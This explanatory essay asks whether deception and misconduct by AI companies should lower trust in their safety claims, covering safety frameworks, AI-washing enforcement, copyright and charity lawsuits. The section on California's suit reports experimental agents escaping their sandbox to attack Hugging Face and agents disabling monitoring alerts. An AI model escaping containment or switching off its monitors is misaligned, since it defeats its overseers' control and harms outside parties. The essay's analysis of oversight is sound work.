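# Whether deceptive or fraudulent conduct by AI companies undermines trust in their safety claims

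## What AI companies claim about safety and why outsiders rely on their word

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) often make safety claims, which are public statements about how dangerous their systems are and what they do to keep them safe. Users, business customers, investors and governments act on these claims, usually with little means of checking them. Some of these companies face accusations of fraud, theft, misleading marketing or broken promises, and in some cases of false statements about safety. Some accusations are much better proved than others. Still, a person who learns that a company misled its customers about one thing may well wonder whether to believe its other claims, including those about whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

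That worry raises three separate questions. The first is whether misconduct should lower a reasonable person's belief in a company's safety claims, and by how much. The second is whether misconduct does lower the public's trust. These two answers can differ, because people may disregard conduct that ought to alarm them, or turn against a company over something unrelated to its safety work. The third is which laws and outside checks could replace belief in the company if that belief is unreliable.

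### Assurances, commitments and warnings

Safety claims come in three kinds, and a company can go wrong with each in a different way.

An assurance is a claim that something is safe or that the company is doing something to make it safe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, contains a short example: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." This is a factual claim that OpenAI currently runs its models inside closed-off computing environments and limits their outgoing connections unless someone permits more.

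Some safety claims are commitments about future conduct. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI "will slow or stop" work on a system when its safeguards fall short and going ahead would carry an unacceptable risk.

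Nobody can call either promise false today, but the company may not mean it, or may mean it now and break it later when keeping it becomes expensive. Both promises also depend on the company's own judgment, since Anthropic decides what it believes and OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable. If the work continues, an outsider cannot tell whether the condition for stopping was never met or the company ignored it.

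A warning is a claim that the company's own technology is dangerous or may become so. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability under the company's own rules. A month later, Anthropic issued a broader warning in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that AI models' abilities were growing so fast that work on preventing harm needed time to catch up.

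Companies rarely keep the three kinds separate. In a single post, Lehane assures readers that OpenAI monitors everything Astra does, including its written reasoning, promises to slow or stop if necessary, and repeats a call for "extreme caution" by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Readers have to separate these statements before they can judge whether to believe the post.

### Frontier developers, safety frameworks and system cards

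Most of the claims at issue come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California legally defined the term in September 2025 in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act in an archive of AI policy documents, describes a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later adjustments to the model. A *large* frontier developer, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, has heavier duties.

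The most important of those duties is to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which sets out the risks the developer tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. SB 53 requires these frameworks to address catastrophes, which the law defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must come about in one of a few ways, such as through expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The legislature acknowledged that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

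OpenAI (2026), for example, presented its framework as an explanation of how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. An older document, the Preparedness Framework, remains in force and covers practices that go beyond the law. The new framework lists four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections; and loss of control over a model. It divides the cyberattack risk into three tiers. A tier 1 model offers roughly the help a person could find in public sources, or assists with known attack methods. A tier 3 model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help.

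Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests it against score thresholds set in advance. A model that scores past a threshold may have entered a higher tier. Staff then weigh other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to provoke dangerous behavior, and reach what OpenAI calls "a holistic judgment". If the remaining risk is too high, the company does not release the model until further safeguards reduce the risk.

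OpenAI's framework binds the company more tightly in some places than in others. The company lists no tiers for manipulation, describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, and says that it "may" seek the views of outside experts. Even with every published test score, a reader could not determine from the framework what OpenAI would decide.

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a particular model. SB 53 requires a large developer, by the time it releases a new frontier model, to publish summaries of the catastrophic risks it assessed, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It may include these summaries in the system card. The developer writes both its framework and its system cards. A framework consists mostly of commitments and a system card mostly of assurances, with an occasional warning in either.

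Many different groups read AI companies' safety claims. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, point out that a better sense of which developers deserve trust could guide users choosing a product, employees, investors, people seeking legal redress and those designing regulation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add insurers. A hospital that wants to buy a model, the insurer that prices the hospital's cover and the regulator who may later have to intervene could all start from the same system card.

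### The information gap

Anyone can question a released model and see how it responds, but outsiders see little of how models are trained, the models a company has not released, or the work it gives to models internally. Brundage and colleagues describe the building, testing and safeguarding of frontier systems as largely opaque to the people who bear the consequences. Published test results are of limited help because they seldom include the exact test conditions or enough detail to judge whether the results would hold elsewhere. Readers also usually cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result, since even careful reading does not reveal what was left out.

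Internal use is even harder for outsiders to see. Frontier developers increasingly use their best models to write code, run research and produce training data for the next generation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions that developers should answer about this practice, including how long the models work without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to get the model to fool its monitors. A faulty or compromised model in this role could introduce weaknesses into code or corrupt the data that trains its successor. The practice is common. Anthropic, as Charnock and colleagues note, has said that its staff widely used its Mythos model in the later stages of the model's development.

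The law only partly closes this gap. Under SB 53, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the state's public records law does not cover these summaries. Developers may also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe and justify the redactions, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to describe how a model has been used to develop and test other models. Charnock and colleagues find that neither the California law nor the European code specifies which facts about internal use developers should disclose.

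AI companies have good reasons for much of their secrecy. Details of internal safeguards could help a competitor or an attacker, and could even help a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, get around those safeguards. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, so they doubt that transparency alone can lead people to trust companies the right amount. But outsiders cannot tell from a redaction whether it hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

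In November 2026, Anthropic announced a training delay whose reasons few outsiders could verify. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported the delay for the news site Axios. On the discussion forum LessWrong, StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quoted the relevant passage of Amodei's essay. According to that passage, the delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, its main purpose is to improve the model's security and alignment (how well its behavior matches what its makers intend), and no safety or security incident prompted it. The public never saw the original schedule, and apart from the few outside evaluators whom Anthropic has begun to let in, hardly anyone beyond its staff can tell whether safety was the reason for the delay. None of this is a reason to think the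 account untrue, but the news report, the forum discussion and whatever credit Anthropic gained from them all rely on Anthropic's own statement.

Philosophers call this kind of reliance belief on testimony, which means accepting something because somebody said it. People learn most of what they know that way. In other industries, though, someone other than the company has usually checked its claims. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Outside evaluators sometimes gain access to AI companies, but typically under one-off contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and the developer can influence what they examine and publish. Lehane concedes that frontier laboratories, including OpenAI and its competitors, "largely set their own rules".

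### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a listener's attitude toward a speaker, and a speaker is trustworthy if they deserve that trust. A skilled liar may be widely trusted without deserving it, while an honest firm with a bad reputation may deserve more trust than it gets. A poll that shows falling trust in a company therefore doesn't prove that the company has become less honest, nor does steady trust prove that it has behaved well. Avin and colleagues, two of whom worked at OpenAI when they wrote, want conditions in which developers can earn trust "if they are trustworthy". That condition matters because raising trust in a company that does not deserve it would make things worse.

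Avin and colleagues also draw on a distinction from research on technology. Trust in an object, such as a bridge, rests mainly on its competence and reliability, while trust in a person or an institution also rests on motives and integrity. Safety claims require both kinds of trust. A reader who relies on OpenAI's sentence about sandboxes assumes that OpenAI is telling the truth about how it runs its models and that its engineers built sandboxes that hold. If OpenAI knew the sentence was untrue, that would be an integrity violation, a breach of trust that shows dishonesty. If the sandboxes leaked despite everyone's best efforts, that would be a competence violation, which shows a lack of skill.

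Accusations of fraud or theft bear on a company's honesty but reveal little about its skill, and even a candid company can be wrong about its own models. OpenAI comes close to admitting this in its discussion of safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those engineers prepare in aviation and nuclear power. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, the company calls them "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI. Two months later, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI described layers of protection that run from sandboxes during research to safeguards against misuse after release. Even if that description is sincere, the layers may not be enough.

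To rely on a company's commitment, outsiders must also trust that the company will keep it. A company can make a promise honestly and still break it when its leadership changes, it runs short of money or a rival suddenly takes the lead.

### Why people distrust warnings too

Many people don't take AI companies' warnings at face value, even though a company would seem to gain nothing by calling its own product dangerous. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic's work on AI risk gets it accused of hype, of "doomerism" (a taste for predicting catastrophe) and of regulatory capture (bending regulation to one's own advantage). The suspicion has some logic, because investors may be impressed by a model with alarming powers, and rules that only a rich company can afford to follow may keep smaller ones out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, sets Amodei's call for a slower pace beside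 Anthropic's commercial position: the company was ahead in the race, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and was talking of a potential market of $30 trillion.

Distrust of a company can thus raise or lower a person's estimate of the danger. Someone who disbelieves the assurance about sandboxes will tend to think OpenAI's models are more dangerous than OpenAI says, while someone who disbelieves the warning about Astra will think they are less dangerous. Either person may be wrong, and refusing to believe anything AI companies say doesn't help determine which one is.

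Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make the risks worse, and is willing to grant, at least for the sake of argument, that Amodei's concern is genuine. But Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself. On this view, someone other than Amodei should set the pace of AI development, whether or not Amodei is sincere.

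## Fraud, theft and misleading marketing: what each accusation means and how far it has been proved

An accusation of fraud, unlike Karpf's objection, depends on what whoever made the statement knew at the time. People also use the word loosely for almost anything they resent a company doing, including conduct that deceived nobody. It helps to know what the company is accused of doing, and how much of that has been proved, before deciding what the accusation implies about its safety claims.

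### What separates fraud from its neighbors

Fraud is making a false statement of material fact, knowing it is false or not caring whether it is true, in order to get others to rely on it. A statement is one of fact if it could in principle be shown to be true or false, and the fact is material if it is important enough to affect the decision of a reasonable consumer, investor or regulator. A customer or investor who sues for damages usually also has to show that they relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

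A company selling a medical chatbot might tell a hospital that outside doctors have tested the chatbot for dangerous advice when none have. The sales director who makes this claim commits fraud if they know it is false or have no idea whether it is true. If they relied on an internal report that wrongly described such a test, they made an honest mistake.

The company may still have broken US consumer law, under which a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something material, even if the company didn't intend it to. The director's statement can therefore be deceptive even though it was honest. A true statement can also be deceptive, for example if doctors did test the chatbot, but only an older version, and nobody told the hospital.

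If the director had only called the chatbot "a partner you can trust", that would be puffery, praise too vague for anyone to prove false, and courts usually impose no liability for it. But courts can let investors sue over claims that sound like ordinary boasting. *The Rising Tide of AI-Washing Cases in Securities Fraud Litigation* (Christie and Manningham, 2026) describes a suit against Upstart, an online lender that claimed its AI model had a "significant advantage" over FICO scores, the standard American credit ratings. The court allowed the suit over that claim, partly because the investors alleged that the model lacked verifiable advantages.

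Promises are harder to classify because a new promise cannot yet be false, but it does tell people what the speaker intends. Suppose a company promises in January to hold back any model that fails a certain safety test. If its executives have already decided to release the next model whatever the result, they are misstating their intentions, and the promise can be fraud. If they mean it but release a failing model in June because a rival has pulled ahead, they have broken a promise without committing fraud. If they announce in May, before any model has failed, that they no longer accept the rule, they have changed their policy, which may anger people who relied on the old rule but does not mislead anyone about the new one. If they quietly drop the rule in May but leave it on the website until December, the company is deceiving its readers from May onward, even if the promise was sincere in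 January.

An outsider often cannot tell an insincere promise from a sincere one that was later broken, because in both cases the company makes a promise and then releases the model. The difference is in what executives wrote and said to each other, which outsiders seldom see without a lawsuit.

### How far an accusation has been proved

Accusations against AI companies can be roughly ranked by how far they have been proved, from news stories to crimes that ended in a prison sentence. Press allegations are the least proved. A reporter may have documents and good witnesses, but nobody has yet had to answer under oath. Next are complaints filed in court, which give only the account of the regulator, prosecutor or private party making the accusation. California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI over its safeguards is at this stage.

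Defendants often ask a judge to dismiss a lawsuit early on, and the judge decides that request by assuming that the alleged facts are true. A ruling that lets the case continue can therefore be mistaken for a verdict. Christie and Manningham, who represent investors, write that a court "upheld the falsity" of statements by Opendoor, which buys homes at prices set by an algorithm. The court had decided only that the investors described a falsehood well enough for the case to continue. It had not decided whether the algorithm really failed to adjust to a changing market, as the investors alleged.

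Many cases end in a settlement in which the company pays or changes its conduct without admitting wrongdoing. Some companies settle because they expect to lose, others because they would rather not risk a trial, even one they might have won. A settlement that follows a government investigation is probably better evidence of wrongdoing than a complaint alone, though it is hard to say how much better.

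A dismissal makes an accusation less credible if the plaintiff could not support it, but has little effect on its credibility if the plaintiff filed too late. In June 2026, a judge dismissed a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, because it had not supported its accusation that OpenAI stole its trade secrets. According to The Straits Times, in *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026), the judge said xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to misappropriate the secrets.

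A court finding on the substance of the accusation is near the top of the ladder. In a civil case, it usually means that the judge or jury thought the accusation more likely true than not. A criminal conviction is at the top, and it requires either proof beyond reasonable doubt or a guilty plea. An accusation on the lowest rung may still be both true and very serious, because the ladder ranks accusations only by how far they have been proved.

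### AI washing

AI washing means making false or exaggerated claims about whether or how well a product uses AI. The term comes from "greenwashing", the same practice with environmental claims. *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets* (Velikodny, 2026) blames competition, which pushes firms to look more technologically sophisticated than they are. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Justice Department bring most of the US government's cases on behalf of investors. The SEC can sue but not prosecute, so the Justice Department handles cases in which the government seeks prison sentences.

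The table draws on *The First Real Test* (Quinn Emanuel, 2026), a survey by a law firm that defends companies against the SEC, and *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (SEC, 2026), a notice of one of the newest settlements.

| Company | What it told investors or clients | What the government says was true | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, investment adviser | It used AI to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big" | It lacked the AI capabilities it advertised | Settled without admission, 2024; $225,000 penalty |
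| Global Predictions, investment adviser | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It lacked the AI capabilities it advertised | Settled without admission, 2024; $175,000 penalty |
| Kubient, advertising technology | Its software had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented about 300% more ad fraud than rival products | It had analyzed no actual data | Former chief executive pleaded guilty; a year and a day in prison |
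| Nate, shopping app | Its AI completed purchases "without human intervention" | Contractors placed the orders by hand | Founder charged in 2025; pleaded not guilty |
| GenesisAI, marketplace for AI models | Revenue would rise as high as $250 million by 2024; customers were on a waitlist | The marketplace was never commercially viable and had no waitlist | Settled without admission, August 2026; founder to pay about $109,000 |

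Only the Kubient case has ended in a conviction. But prosecutors described the crime as an accounting fraud scheme, so the guilty plea does not by itself prove everything the SEC alleged about the software.

The Nate case would be the clearest example of fraud if prosecutors proved it. They allege that the founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million while claiming that the app's AI succeeded 93% to 97% of the time. They say the true automation rate was "effectively zero" and that workers in the Philippines, and later Romania, did the shopping. Saniger also allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that tracked automation and had investors' orders handled first so that they would go smoothly. This conduct would suggest he knew his claims were false, because a founder who sincerely overrated the software would have had little reason to hide the dashboard.

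GenesisAI shows how a company can break the law with much less dishonesty. It raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 small investors, using forecasts that the SEC says had no reasonable basis. But the SEC accused the company and its founder only of negligence, meaning they should have known better. The settlement rests on a part of American securities law that forbids careless misstatements as well as deliberate ones.

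Every company in the table is small, and none is a frontier developer. The cases show that some people who sell AI lie about it, as some sellers do in most industries with eager investors. These cases are poor evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

Enforcement continued in 2026. Quinn Emanuel reports that the SEC's enforcement director describes a "back to basics" approach centered on offering, accounting and disclosure fraud, which covers most AI washing, and that a new SEC unit's remit includes AI-related fraud. The firm acknowledges that the agency may be doing less enforcement overall. In October, Romero (2026) reported in *Fake signals, frozen accounts* that the SEC had sued two shell entities that allegedly impersonated real financial advisers and took $12.5 million from more than 300 investors using nonexistent AI trading signals. These are allegations in a filed complaint,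 and they describe an ordinary fraud that used AI to attract investors.

Private investors are also suing. *Inflated AI claims are under fire* (Weiner, 2026) cites a count of 51 AI-related securities class actions in five years, most of which included allegations that companies overstated or misrepresented their AI. According to Weiner, a securities litigator, early cases tended to concern technology that did not exist, while in newer ones the company often does use AI and the parties dispute whether it makes a real difference to the business. Law firms sell advice on this subject, so they have some reason to describe the danger as growing. Nobody yet knows how far liability for AI washing extends, because the earlier companies settled. Saniger's case was the first on course for a trial, and in June 2026 it was still at an early stage, with pretrial motions due in September.

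### Evolv and the independent test

One AI-washing case concerned a safety product. Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners for the entrances of schools, hospitals and stadiums, and more than 800 schools had them. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, Evolv advertised that its AI would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless items, and would cut labor costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In its November 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that the scanners flagged laptops and water bottles but reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone carried into a school in October 2022 and used to stab a student.

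After the stabbing, school officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. Any detector involves this trade-off. Evolv could plausibly claim that the scanner found more weapons at a high setting, and that it let people through without emptying their pockets at a low one. A school that heard both claims would have expected the scanner to do both at once, but according to the FTC it could not do so.

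A second charge concerned Evolv's evidence. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, says that Evolv promoted a test report from a sports security center as the work of "a trusted, fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored luncheons at its conferences. Of all the AI-washing cases, this charge is the closest to the problem of AI safety claims, because a school could not easily have run such a test itself and the claim of independence implied that it did not need to.

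Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing, according to the BBC, whose own investigations had already found the company's claim to detect all weapons to be false. The settlement bars Evolv from making unsupported claims and lets certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, but it imposes no fine. Ferguson, who became the FTC's chair two months later, fully supported the complaint but noted that a 2021 Supreme Court decision had stopped the agency from obtaining money under the provision it used here. A company that misleads schools about a weapons scanner may therefore lose only some contracts, at least when the FTC brings the case under that provision.

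### Meta and the leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and advertised its high score on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers to the same question. Maverick ranked second overall, but the version on the leaderboard was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation. The downloadable version behaved differently and ranked about 32nd when LMArena tested it.

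Meta's announcement had called the leaderboard version "experimental", so a careful reader could have noticed the difference. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized. Meta denied a separate rumor that it had trained its models on the test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit".

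This is a press allegation, although nobody disputes that the two versions differed. As with the hospital that hears about a test of an older chatbot, the score was real but belonged to a different version from the one on offer. It is arguable whether the small-print label was enough to prevent deception. Calling it fraud would require evidence that Meta meant readers to confuse the two versions, and LeCun's remark, though damaging, is not enough to show that.

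### Anthropic and the pirated books

The best-documented accusation against a frontier developer is of theft. In August 2024 three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books without permission. Anthropic replied that its copying was fair use, a rule of American copyright law that allows some copying without permission, depending on its purpose, the kind of work, how much is taken and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled partly for each side (*Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, 2025).

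Anthropic won the part of the case about training. Alsup called the use of books to train Claude "exceedingly transformative", meaning that it turned them into something with a different purpose. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their work, and Alsup compared the training to a person reading widely and then writing something new. He also ruled that Anthropic was entitled to buy printed books, cut off the bindings and scan the pages, as it had done with millions of them.

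Alsup ruled against Anthropic on the pirated copies. Before it bought any books, the company had downloaded more than seven million from pirate sites. Ben Mann, one of its founders, took 196,640 from a collection called Books3 in early 2021 and at least five million from Library Genesis that June, and Alsup wrote that Mann knew both were pirated. The company took at least two million more from a third site in 2022. It could have bought books, but wanted to avoid what Amodei called the "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic kept the pirated files after deciding not to train on them. Alsup held that building a permanent library out of stolen copies was a separate use and was not fair use. As Fortune (2025) reported, he added that buying a book later would not absolve Anthropic of liability for stealing it, though it might affect the damages.

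Press reports tend to conflate the two rulings. The full headline of Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) also mentions that Anthropic used the books to train Claude, so a reader could easily conclude that the training was the offense.

The parties settled in August 2025, before trial, and a different judge granted final approval on July 20, 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the sum at $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 listed works. *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), by Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about scams, calls this the largest recovery ever in a copyright suit. By early September the blog had reported three appeals, two from law firms seeking a share of the fees and one from an author whose objections the judge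 had rejected.

Anthropic had a strong reason to settle even if it thought it might win, so the large payment is not necessarily an admission of guilt. The law allows up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, or more than $72 billion for the whole list. The earlier ruling is better evidence because it is a court's decision on the substance and rests largely on Anthropic's own documents. But it came before trial, when the judge had to read disputed facts in the authors' favor. Anthropic conceded bad faith only for the sake of argument, and Alsup said his ruling was not based on it. No jury ever decided whether the infringement was deliberate.

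### Musk and the stolen charity

Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of stealing a charity. He helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million in its early years. It later built a large for-profit business and was worth $852 billion by the time of the trial. Musk alleged that Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, had accepted the money for a charitable purpose, abandoned that purpose and grown rich as a result. Brockman testified that his stake was worth about $30 billion. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he could not have control.

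Musk withdrew the suit's fraud claims shortly before the trial, and the judge approved the withdrawal on April 24, according to Mealey's *2 Fraud Claims Dropped From Upcoming Musk-OpenAI Trial* (2026). His lawyers said they wanted to streamline the case, according to a filing quoted in *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026) on the law blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The remaining claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, did not require them to prove a lie, which may also have influenced the decision. The trial therefore did not test whether Altman and Brockman committed fraud.

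On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a jury found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing OpenAI. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the remaining claims as untimely, without deciding them on their merits.

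A deadline of this kind concerns when the plaintiff should have acted, so a juror could believe that Altman betrayed the charity, or that there was nothing to betray, and reach the same verdict. Musk called it a "calendar technicality", which is fair enough, and announced an appeal, as The Decoder (2026) reported. But he was wrong to imply that the jury had accepted his accusation when he wrote that the only question was "WHEN they did it". The jury also did not decide what to make of the testimony about Altman's honesty from former colleagues, including Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer.

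The verdict weakens the suggestion that OpenAI's leaders acted behind Musk's back, because it implies that he knew enough about their plans to sue more than three years before he did. It has no bearing on whether they were entitled to do what they did.

### How much dishonesty each accusation shows

The accusation against Nate's founder would show the most dishonesty if proved, but it remains unproved. He is accused of telling prospective investors a specific lie and taking steps to keep them from finding out. Kubient's former chief executive admitted to fraud, and that admission is the firmest evidence of lying in any of these cases.

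Evolv comes next, mainly because of the test report. A company can overrate its own scanner in good faith, but it is hard to see how one could help remove bad results from a report and then innocently call the report fully independent. The FTC never had to prove that charge. The leaderboard affair ranks lower because Meta did label the model as experimental, though not very prominently.

The charge against OpenAI's leaders is hard to rank by dishonesty because it depends on what they intended. If they took Musk's money while planning to drop the charitable purpose, they were about as dishonest as anything alleged against Nate. But they may have meant what they said in 2015 and later concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money, in which case they may have wronged donors without deceiving them. GenesisAI's forecasts, as the SEC described them, were more careless than dishonest,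 and puffery involves very little of either fault.

Copying books is a different fault from lying to buyers. The evidence that Anthropic's founders knew what they were doing is stronger than in most of the other cases, but the authors claimed that the company took their work, and they did not need to show that it said anything false. The episode does show that Anthropic's leaders were willing to ignore other people's legal rights when respecting them would have been slow and expensive. That is a reason to worry about the company's commitments, which may also become slow and expensive to keep. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would misreport safety test results.

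## Accusations that the safety claims themselves were false

A reader who knows that Anthropic pirated books still has to guess whether the company would describe the dangers of its models honestly. Other accusations require less guesswork because they concern safety claims directly. Some critics allege that a developer described safeguards that did not work, and others that it broke or withdrew a safety promise. Only a few of these accusations, if true, would show that a company lied. A company can also mislead people by leaving out facts, write a rule so loosely that it can later dispute what the rule required, or openly change a policy that people relied on.

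### California's suit over contained testing

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over how it tests experimental models and what it told the public about those tests. Florida had already sued in June over the finished product, ChatGPT. The Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman claiming company concealed serious risks* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. California's case concerns internal testing, which outsiders are least able to check.

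The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to stop them from breaking out and doing damage.

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. OpenAI announced the breakout on July 21 and acknowledged in an August report that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them.

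The sentence about sandboxes in OpenAI's framework could be literally true of a flawed sandbox, so a sandbox failure alone does not show deception. The state also needs evidence about what OpenAI knew or left out. It alleges that the company tested models it "knew to be dangerous in a flawed and exploitable testing environment", broke its own internal policies, and stripped experimental models of protections that it builds into released ones. Developers often have a good reason to remove protections, because testers cannot see the worst a model could do if it refuses dangerous requests, but a model without those protections needs a stronger sandbox.

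The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' computers. Ignoring the signs would be an integrity violation, in the terms used earlier, because the company would have had reason to know that its assurance of constant oversight was untrue. If staff missed them, the oversight was poor but the people who vouched for it may have been sincere, which would make it a competence violation. The state has not yet committed to either account.

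The state's most specific charge concerns how often OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing. The state says OpenAI told investigators this had happened more than 80 times, but Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI left about two-thirds of its known failures out of its public account, which matters for judging how well the sandboxes held. However, "losing control" has no settled meaning, and the larger figure may include brief or harmless lapses. The state complains that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, so the gap may stay unexplained unless a court orders the company to produce more.

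Bonta also uses OpenAI's later disclosures against it. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, notes an October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and research published a month later that found more capable models are harder to supervise. Both make earlier claims of robust monitoring look overconfident, but a company intent on hiding its problems would not have disclosed these findings.

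OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company added that it had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. This response addresses the charge of recklessness better than the charge of deception. Other labs' trouble with containment does not show that OpenAI described its own trouble accurately, and reports written after July cannot show what the public understood before then.

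According to Xinhua, OpenAI said after the attack that the July incident did not affect customer data, while Hugging Face said that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI meant its own customers, but a person who read only OpenAI's might have wrongly concluded that neither company's customers were affected.

The complaint is less than three weeks old, and no court has ruled on any of its allegations. California wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, repay any money it obtained improperly, give up any resulting profits and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The state is suing partly under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, including misleading statements. It is also suing under public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community,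 so it could win that claim without proving that OpenAI deceived anyone.

The public evidence suggests omission more than lying. OpenAI appears to have described its containment confidently and said less about how often it failed. That assessment could change if internal messages show that the people giving the assurances already knew about the escapes.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed rule

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, without the safeguards required by the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's older safety document. Altman said the model was the first to reach the framework's "high" level of cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for such models, designed to stop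 them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. SB 53 had come into force a month earlier, so a breach of the framework could also have been a breach of California law.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the rule. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI reads the rule as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and so did not need the safeguards.

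That defense depends on the model's abilities as well as on the meaning of the rule. If GPT-5.3-Codex was capable of long-range autonomy, OpenAI broke the rule even under its own interpretation. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure this ability and relies on substitute tests, backed by the judgment of its staff, including an internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project responded that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

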